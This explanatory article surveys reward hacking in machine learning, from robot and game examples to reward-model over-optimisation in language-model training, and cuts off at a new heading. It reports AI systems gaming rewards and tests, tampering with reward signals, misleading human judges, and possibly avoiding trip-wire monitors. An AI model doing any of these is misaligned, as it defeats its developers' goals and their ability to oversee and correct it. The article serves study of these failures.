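# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and why image generators are also rewarded for matching the prompt

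## What a reward is and what it means to hack one

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system earns a high score on the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. It now occurs in simulated robots, chatbots, image generators and programs that write software. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes it to developers using user ratings in place of helpful conversation, benchmark scores in place of competence, and passed tests in place of working code. Each of these measures only partly tracks what developers care about.

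### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to learn to clean a flat. At any moment the robot and its surroundings are in some *state*, which includes the robot's position, its battery charge and where the dust lies. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or switching on the suction. The action changes the state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is one point for every gram of dust that enters the bin. Then the cycle starts again from the new state.

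In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines the *policy* as the rule the learner uses to select actions. In every state, the policy gives each possible action a probability. An untrained policy gives actions roughly equal probabilities, so the robot wanders. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward and lowers that of the rest.

"More reward" here means a larger total over time, called the *return*. In the most common version, later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a point counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, and a point at every step forever adds up to 10. Collecting one point at every step forever therefore gives a higher return than finishing the job for a single reward of eight points.

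The same terms apply to language models and image generators as well as to robots. For a language model, the state is the user's request plus the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward is often one score for the finished answer. For an image generator, the reward is a score given when the picture is complete.

In all these cases the training process receives only the number, which grades what the system did without showing what it should have done or why somebody chose that reward. If the vacuum cleaner happens to tip its bin on to the carpet and suck the dust up again, it collects points for the same dust twice, and training strengthens the habit just as it would strengthen good cleaning.

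### What designers want and what they measure

The owner of the flat wants a clean floor. This is the *true objective*, meaning what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The *proxy reward* is the number the policy learns to maximise instead, in this case the grams of dust in the bin. The two usually match well enough, since picking up more dust tends to leave a cleaner floor.

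A proxy can be harmless without matching the true objective exactly. For example, a proxy that doubled every true score would lead training to the same policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of possible outputs. The dust-counting reward is misspecified because it ranks dumping out dust and collecting it again above leaving a clean floor alone, while the owner prefers the clean floor left alone.

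*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes two sources of proxy rewards. Designers can write the reward by hand, as a formula or a short program like the dust counter. They can also have people rate or compare examples of the system's behaviour, then train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements for new examples. A learned reward is useful because people can often recognise a good result that they could not define. It is still a proxy, because the network can be wrong about cases unlike those in its training data, and the people who supplied the judgements can be wrong too.

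### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

*Reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward in a way that fails or damages the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from a 2017 robotics experiment. The researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, which earned the reward without the harder task of picking the block up and stacking it.

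Krakovna and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, meaning behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome. Most writers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" to mean nearly the same thing. If there is a difference, specification gaming is slightly broader, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By their definition, a simulated walker that slides along the floor by exploiting a physics bug counts as specification gaming even if nobody would change its reward.

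Definitions also differ on what has to happen before the word "hacking" applies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* requires only that some combination of state and action exists for which the proxy is far higher than the true reward. By that standard, the dust counter is a case of hacking even before any robot has tipped a bin. In 2022, Joar Skalse, with Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, published what they call the first formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The second definition is more useful in practice because almost every proxy has a flaw somewhere, and developers need to know whether a model will learn to exploit it.

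*Over-optimisation* means training past the point where more proxy reward brings less of the true objective. Both can rise together for a long time before the true objective starts to fall later in the same run. In language models this late stage can be easy to recognise, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives nonsensical text as the typical symptom.

### Tampering with the reward, and learning the wrong goal

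Two other failures are often listed with reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues include both among its "synonymous or closely related" concepts. They are related, but a designer who confuses them will choose the wrong fix.

*Reward tampering* is interference with the mechanism that delivers the reward. A vacuum cleaner would be tampering if it overwrote its dust counter's memory with a large number, whereas the bin-tipping vacuum cleaner leaves the counter working as the engineers built it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction and explicitly excludes gaming a reward function from tampering. Its real-life example is a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain and gave the rat a button that switched it on. The rats kept pressing and forgot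 to eat and sleep, because the electrode supplied the pleasure signal that normally accompanies food and rest.

Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, rather than as a separate problem from reward hacking. The case for separating them is that a better reward formula can fix hacking but not tampering, because a system able to overwrite the old formula can also overwrite the new one.

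In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the policy learns a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the policy still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Reaching the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward did not favour either one.

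Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy still acts competently. A policy that gets stuck or acts at random in a new setting has lost its abilities, which is a different and usually milder problem.

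The score itself helps to tell the cases apart. A policy that hacks its reward has a high score and disappointed designers. The CoinRun policy, in its new levels, had a low score by the designers' own correct measure. (Langosco and colleagues call "go right" a proxy too, but theirs is a proxy that the policy picked up, whereas a proxy reward is one that the designers supplied.)

### Charging the policy for moving away

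Designers who cannot find every flaw in a proxy can still limit how far training on it changes the policy. The usual method needs a *reference model*, the model as it was before reward training. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019 to keep a copy of the initial language model for this purpose. That model already writes fluent text, and designers don't want the new policy to move too far from it.

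*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference model. For each output the new policy produces, the probability under the new policy is divided by the probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The measure is usefully asymmetric. It rises steeply when the policy favours outputs that the reference model almost never produced, and it becomes infinite if the policy produces an output to which the reference model gave zero probability.

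Training then maximises the *penalised objective*, which appears in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in this form:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The developers choose β (beta), the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. For a language model, they commonly apply the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) and add the reward once, at the end.

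Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, A and B. The reference model produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the proxy reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Without a penalty, training pushes the policy towards producing B every time. With β set to 0.5, the penalty is half the KL divergence. For a policy that produces B 45% of the time, the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.10) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.90), or about 0.41, so the penalty is about 0.2.

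| Share of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Penalised objective (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference model) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

The best policy produces B about 45% of the time. Its probabilities come from multiplying each output's reference probability by e raised to the power reward / β, then rescaling so that they add up to 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as tilting the reference model towards high-reward outputs. A smaller β makes the tilt stronger. The best share of B is only 23% at β = 1, but above 99.9% at β = 0.1, where the penalty has almost no effect.

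The calculation is the same whether or not B deserves its point. If B is a real improvement, the penalty at β = 0.5 limits the policy to 45% good outputs when it could have reached 100%. If B is an exploit, the policy still produces it four and a half times as often as the reference model did. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

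According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training from human feedback still used the penalty as of 2026. Some recent large runs that train language models to reason, however, have dropped it. At least one of those runs took its reward from fixed rules instead of a learned model. This may partly explain the difference, because a fixed rule has no learned errors to exploit, though it can still fail to capture what its designers meant.

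An image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers can train it on the score of an aesthetic predictor, a model that estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. The predictor used in *PRDP* (2024) receives only the picture, so an attractive picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a sunset or a bicycle. Training on this score alone therefore doesn't reward the generator for following the prompt. In the paper's experiments, a generator trained this way without a KL penalty came to produce similar images for every prompt.

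## Agents that exploited hand-written rewards, from the 1990s to 2016

In the 1990s, researchers found that a policy can exploit a hand-written reward even when the reward fits in one sentence. The problem is therefore not limited to rewards like an aesthetic predictor, which is a large neural network that nobody can check line by line.

In one early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent (a system that acts and learns from the results) to ride a simulated bicycle, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The agent had to keep its balance and steer to a goal a kilometre away.

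A reward only for reaching the goal would have been almost useless at the start of training. An untrained rider falls over long before it gets there, so every attempt scores the same and the scores don't show which attempts were better. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. The idea comes from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for getting closer to the behaviour they want.

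In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on roughly half of each circle and was not penalised on the rest. Riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so circling helped the agent balance.

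### Why the circle paid

Suppose the agent starts ten steps from the goal. It earns +1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away from it. Riding straight to the goal earns ten points and ends the ride. A loop of two steps forward and two steps back earns two points per lap, and the agent can repeat it forever. If reaching the goal earns another 100 points, the straight ride earns 110 in total, and the loop has earned more than that by the end of lap 56.

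Discounting later rewards weakens the effect. With a discount rate of 0.99, endless laps are worth about 50 points, so the straight ride is better if the arrival reward is 100 points but not if it is 20. The designers would have to find a safe balance between the two rewards by trial and error, and do it again whenever the distances changed.

Charging the agent one point for each step away from the goal is a simpler fix. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule called *potential-based shaping*, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains using a bicycle. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its ordinary reward plus this bonus:

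F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount rate. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, the bonus is the change in potential. For the bicycle, a natural potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, so the potential is −10 at the starting point and 0 at the goal. The table shows one lap of the loop under both rules.

| Step | Distance to goal afterwards | Bonus with no charge for moving away | Potential afterwards | Potential-based bonus |
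|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +1 | −9 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | +1 | −8 | +1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | −9 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Whole lap | | +2 | | 0 |

The agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the potential-based bonuses cancel except for the potentials at the start and end of a path. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so its bonuses add up to zero, whatever its shape and whatever potentials the designer chose.

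The same cancellation is also why the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Every route from the start to the goal collects a total bonus of 0 − (−10) = 10 points, whether the agent rides straight there or wanders first, so the bonus doesn't change how the routes rank.

With discounting, the terms still cancel because of the γ in the formula. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy. Klassen shows that the bonus changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. This holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

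Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the condition is necessary, meaning that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environments.

The potential still has to be informative to speed up learning. The ideal choice for Φ is the highest return that the agent can achieve from each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice designers use an estimate. In one experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

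Potential-based shaping keeps an added bonus from changing which policy is best, so it cannot fix a reward that was wrong to begin with. If the owner of the dust-counting vacuum cleaner adds a potential-based bonus for approaching dusty corners, the best policy is still to tip out the bin and collect the same dust again.

### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar loop in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

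The trained agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It turned in a wide circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues use the boat as an example of bad shaping. They treat the points for targets as a bonus meant to help the agent finish the race, and say the boat circled because the bonus was not potential-based. If the agent had also had a sufficient reward for finishing, the designers could have used Ng, Harada and Russell's rule to fix the problem, rewarding progress along the course and penalizing lost ground so that a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

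But OpenAI describes the target score as the main reward, with no separate reward for progress. If so, shaping could not have solved the problem, because circling would have remained the best policy under any potential-based bonus. The designers would have had to replace the score itself. A designer has to know which part of a reward is the goal and which part is encouragement before the shaping rule can help.

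### Radios, dolphins and a list of sixty

Exploits of this kind also occur outside reinforcement learning. A *genetic algorithm* generates many candidate designs, keeps the ones that score best, and randomly changes them to produce the next generation. The score serves as a reward. In 1994 Karl Sims used this approach to evolve virtual creatures that he hoped would walk or crawl to a target. Some became tall and rigid, and reached the target by falling over. Making taller creatures start further away fixed this.

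*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a stranger case with real electronics. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One evolved circuit instead worked as a radio and picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Its output looked right by their measure, but the circuit depended on equipment that nobody had considered part of the experiment.

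Inspecting such a design does not always reveal an exploit, because engineers may not understand how even a legitimate solution works. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining the circuits that followed the rules.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also describes a program that won games by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Its other example is a captive dolphin in Mississippi, whose handler wanted a clean pool and gave it fish each time it brought in rubbish. The dolphin hid rubbish in a corner of the pool and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

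By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. The list is good evidence that many kinds of system exploit their scores, but not of how often this happens, because people send in the surprising cases rather than the many training runs in which the reward worked.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the research. When researchers use a game only to test a learning algorithm, an agent that finds an unexpected way to score is a sign that the algorithm works. The exploit is a problem when they want the agent to do the intended task, such as finishing the boat race.

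### Six causes of reward hacking

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published six months before the boat race example, that such cases have general causes that make it hard for anyone to choose the right reward, rather than each being the fault of one careless designer. They listed six causes and illustrated several of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

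The robot can only judge the office through its sensors. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can earn that reward by shutting its eyes. Amodei and colleagues call this a *partially observed goal*. In principle, there is always a reward based on the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but this reward often depends on long, complicated histories, which makes it too hard to use.

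*Complicated systems* give an agent more to exploit. More code makes a bug more likely, and a more capable agent has more strategies for reaching it. The paper's example is Super Mario, a video game in which a player can in principle run arbitrary code by making the right moves.

Some goals, such as making a room look tidy, involve *abstract rewards*, which designers may need to train a neural network to compute. An agent can then exploit the network's mistakes. For instance, a network that scores photographs of offices might give its highest score to a meaningless pattern, and a robot that discovered the pattern could earn that score without cleaning.

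The fourth cause is *Goodhart's law*, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more of the office. But if the designers reward the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The boat race is a good example of this law, since a high score had seemed a reasonable sign of good racing until an agent trained on the score alone.

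In a *feedback loop*, a score reinforces itself. Suppose a website displays its most popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which make those advertisements look even more popular. A short burst of interest can make an advertisement permanently dominant, even though the designers only wanted clicks to show which advertisements were useful.

Finally, *environmental embedding* means that a computer or sensor has to calculate the reward. An agent that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues consider this, called reward tampering, a particularly difficult form of hacking. They worry most about systems in which a person supplies the reward, because the agent could then gain by coercing or harming that person.

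The six causes overlap, and the paper describes feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, so the list works better as a checklist for designers than as a way to classify cases. Even a careful designer can miss an item on it. For the Lego task of putting a red block on a blue one, Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

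### The remedies proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten approaches, which they called preliminary. Several are mainly defences against tampering. If an agent plans ahead, designers could reward it for the future it predicts. The current reward function would then give a low score to any plan to replace that function. Designers could also hide information from the agent about how its reward is calculated. They could isolate the reward mechanism from the agent and test it thoroughly, though no amount of testing will find every bug.

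Another option is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. But then further training can't correct the function's mistakes. A more ambitious proposal would make the agent indifferent to certain parts of the world, such as the contents of its own reward function, though designers would still have to choose the right parts.

Other proposals deal with errors in the reward itself. The simplest is to cap the reward, which removes the incentive to pursue rare strategies that earn enormous rewards. Amodei and colleagues note that a cap would not stop the cleaning robot from shutting its eyes. It might not have helped with the boat either, because an agent circling in the lagoon could still have reached a cap on the total score set at the level of a good race.

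Combining several rewards is more promising for a case like that. The designers could average them or take the lowest. If they had scored the boat on both hitting targets and finishing, and used the lower score, circling for ever would have earned nothing. The method fails when one behaviour scores well on every reward without doing the task, for example when a cleaning robot can cover both of the cameras that look for dirt.

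For learned rewards, the paper recommends training the reward network on misleading inputs to make it harder to fool. It also suggests making the reward function an agent that would search for situations that the trained system scores highly but a person would score badly. The reward function could then respond instead of staying fixed, but it would have to be more capable than the agent it checks.

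The last proposal is a *trip wire*. Designers deliberately leave a plausible weakness in the system, monitor it, and stop the agent if it exploits it. This can reveal that an agent will hack its reward, but it does not prevent hacking. A capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while exploiting a less obvious weakness.

Ten years later, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls reward hacking a daily practical issue. Its examples include a drone that earns reward for covering users and hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. The book advises developers to record measures of the real task separately from the training reward. This would have revealed the boat's reward hacking at once, because the number of finished races would have stayed near zero while the score rose.

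Separate records can reveal a bad reward, but somebody still has to write a better one. OpenAI proposed three ways to reduce the need for hand-written rewards. An agent could imitate people playing the game, since nearly all of them try to finish the race. It could also learn from many similar games that racing usually means reaching the end, although it might learn the wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road is a minor fault, and apply it where doing so is dangerous. Finally, people could judge the agent's behaviour during training. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

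## Rewards learned from human judgement, and the first exploits of them, 2017 to 2020

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested this kind of human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people could watch two attempts and say which went better, but it is not clear how to calculate a score from the robot's sensor readings.

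Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgements of less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, then used the model to score the rest. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for people to watch and score themselves. Demonstrating a task for a robot to copy is also difficult if the robot's body is nothing like a human one.

### From choices to a reward

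Christiano and colleagues had a person watch two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the one in which better things happened. The person could also call a tie. If the person answered "can't tell", the researchers discarded the pair. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward, r, is the sum of those numbers. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts the rewards of clips A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

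P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). It gives 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead and 88% when A is two points ahead. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model gives clip A two points and clip B one point, so it predicts A with 73% probability. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B.

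Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap between the two rewards, and the loss falls to 0.13 when the gap reaches two points. If they choose B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is almost three times as large because the model had given that choice a low probability. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip and pulls the rewards together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps a mistaken click from changing the model too much.

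The policy trains on the predicted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Meanwhile, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and the researchers keep updating the reward model with these comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as the tasks' hand-written rewards.

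### Reward models that stopped learning

Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a video game similar to table tennis, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

A program made the comparisons in this test, always preferring the clip with the higher game score, so human error cannot explain the result. The problem arose because the clips showed only the agent's early play. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the clips probably included many examples of losing a point and hardly any of winning one. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented the problem, because the reward model then received examples of the agent's current play.

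In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a stricter test on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model that received up to 6,800 comparisons during training. The researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

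Training a new agent on a finished reward model did not produce a significantly better agent in any of the nine games, even though the new agent had the benefit of every comparison from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to timing. Their reward models matched the game score well over 1,000 steps of play but less well over 25, so an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. Comparisons also show which clip is better but not by how much. The result is the same whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100, and the model can learn the difference only if it happens to see clips with scores in between.

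The same loopholes did little lasting harm when people or the program kept supplying comparisons. The score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes. But once the agent used an exploit often, clips of it appeared in the new comparisons and ranked below clips of better play. The reward model then learned to score the exploit lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

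### When people reward the wrong thing

Fresh comparisons help only if people judge the new behaviour correctly. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the people judging Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball drop, because the game then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised the character's deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The reward model had learned what the judges preferred, so more of the same judgements would have reinforced the mistake.

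The camera's view can also mislead human judges. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera. Judges rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### From games to summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People chose the best of four texts, and the researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that handles four options. They also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. When they trained a model without the penalty to score highly with a program that recognises positive product reviews, the model produced gibberish.

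The method worked well for style. GPT-2 learned from only 5,000 human choices to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive way, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's about 86% of the time. Collecting new choices during training made no difference for this task.

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train models to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion website Reddit. Collecting the choices during training seemed to help. People preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time over those from a model trained only on choices between the original model's outputs. But the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

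The judges preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. They had told the judges to penalise false statements but said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Some judges also seem to have used copying as a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the judges only about 40% of the time.

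It is debatable whether this was reward hacking. Copying made the summaries more accurate: the researchers found the copying model accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts, compared with 8 of 30 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But they had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. Collecting new labels continuously did not reveal the problem, and it made the judges' work harder to check in time.

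Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore collected comparisons in large batches. They trained the judges, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. In one test, judges now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team also used larger language models. People preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

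### Optimising the summaries too hard

Stiennon and colleagues then measured how far they could optimize a policy against its reward model before the reward model stopped being useful. They trained several policies on an earlier version of the reward model, changing only the weight of the KL penalty, β. One policy reached a KL divergence of 3.8 at β = 0.10, another reached 19 at β = 0.05, and a third had a divergence of 250.

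People compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. With light optimisation, they liked the summaries more than before. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people's preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, so a higher score went with a worse summary. (Later researchers fitted curves to this rise and fall.)

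ROUGE, a hand-written measure, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with a learned reward by generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one that each measure scored highest. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked and then fell with both measures, but with ROUGE it peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

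Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. On a section of Reddit for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end. About two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, so good summaries had probably often included that question. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it preferred a post's title written twice to the title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

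### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model is most accurate on outputs similar to those in its training data. Training a policy on its scores changes which outputs the policy produces and favours any output the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this *distribution shift*, a difference between the examples a model learned from and those it has to judge.

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of summary. Half are mediocre and deserve 0 points, nearly half are good and deserve 2, and one in a thousand is nonsense and deserves −3. The reward model scores the mediocre and good summaries correctly but gives the nonsense 5 points. The table shows the best policy for each β, calculated as in the earlier example by multiplying each output's original probability by e^(reward / β).

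| β | Mediocre | Good | Nonsense | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 0.7% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 12% | 85% | 3.4% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 55% | 44% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.0 | −3.0 |

At first, the policy raises its score mostly by replacing mediocre summaries with good ones, so the true reward also rises. Once few mediocre summaries are left, it can raise its score further only by producing more nonsense. Every row uses the same reward model, whose error does little harm in the reference model's outputs but ruins the last policy.

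Testing the reward model before training would probably miss this error, because only about one in 500 pairs of summaries from the reference model would contain any nonsense. A reward model can therefore have excellent test accuracy and still be unsafe to optimise.

Stiennon and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. Their larger reward model agreed with human judges on about 70% of pairs of summaries written by models without reward training, but on only 62% of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. The judges also agreed with one another less often on the second set, so part of the drop may be because the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

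Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a classifier mislabel an animal that any person would recognise. The classifier may be accurate on ordinary photographs, but the attacker searches for its mistakes. Reinforcement learning searches a reward model in a similar way, although nobody intends to fool the reward model.

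The comparison is imperfect because an attacker usually keeps the altered picture close to the original, whereas a policy can move far from the reward model's training data. Attackers also often use the classifier's internal calculations to choose their changes, but the policies in these experiments learned only from the scores of their own outputs.

The remedies are also similar. Ibarz and colleagues compare their use of fresh labels to *adversarial training*, in which developers add misleading examples with the correct labels to a classifier's training data. With fresh labels, the policy itself finds the misleading examples. In the table, about 69% of pairs from the policy at β = 0.5 contain nonsense, so people comparing those pairs would soon reveal the reward model's mistake.

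Stiennon and colleagues used fresh labels in this way, training their final reward models partly on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from two policies that they had optimised on an earlier reward model. But a new reward model can have new errors, which a policy may learn to exploit in the next round of training, and each round needs more human labelling. Their full dataset of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours to collect.

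The KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the range of outputs that the reward model can already score reliably, and fresh labels widen that range.

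## Formal accounts of hacking, and what follows from leaving something out of the reward

A reward model that overrates nonsense is wrong about something it is meant to measure. A proxy can also do harm by leaving something out, even when all its measurements are correct. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising such a proxy leaves people worse off than they were before.

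In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

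The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

### A budget of ten

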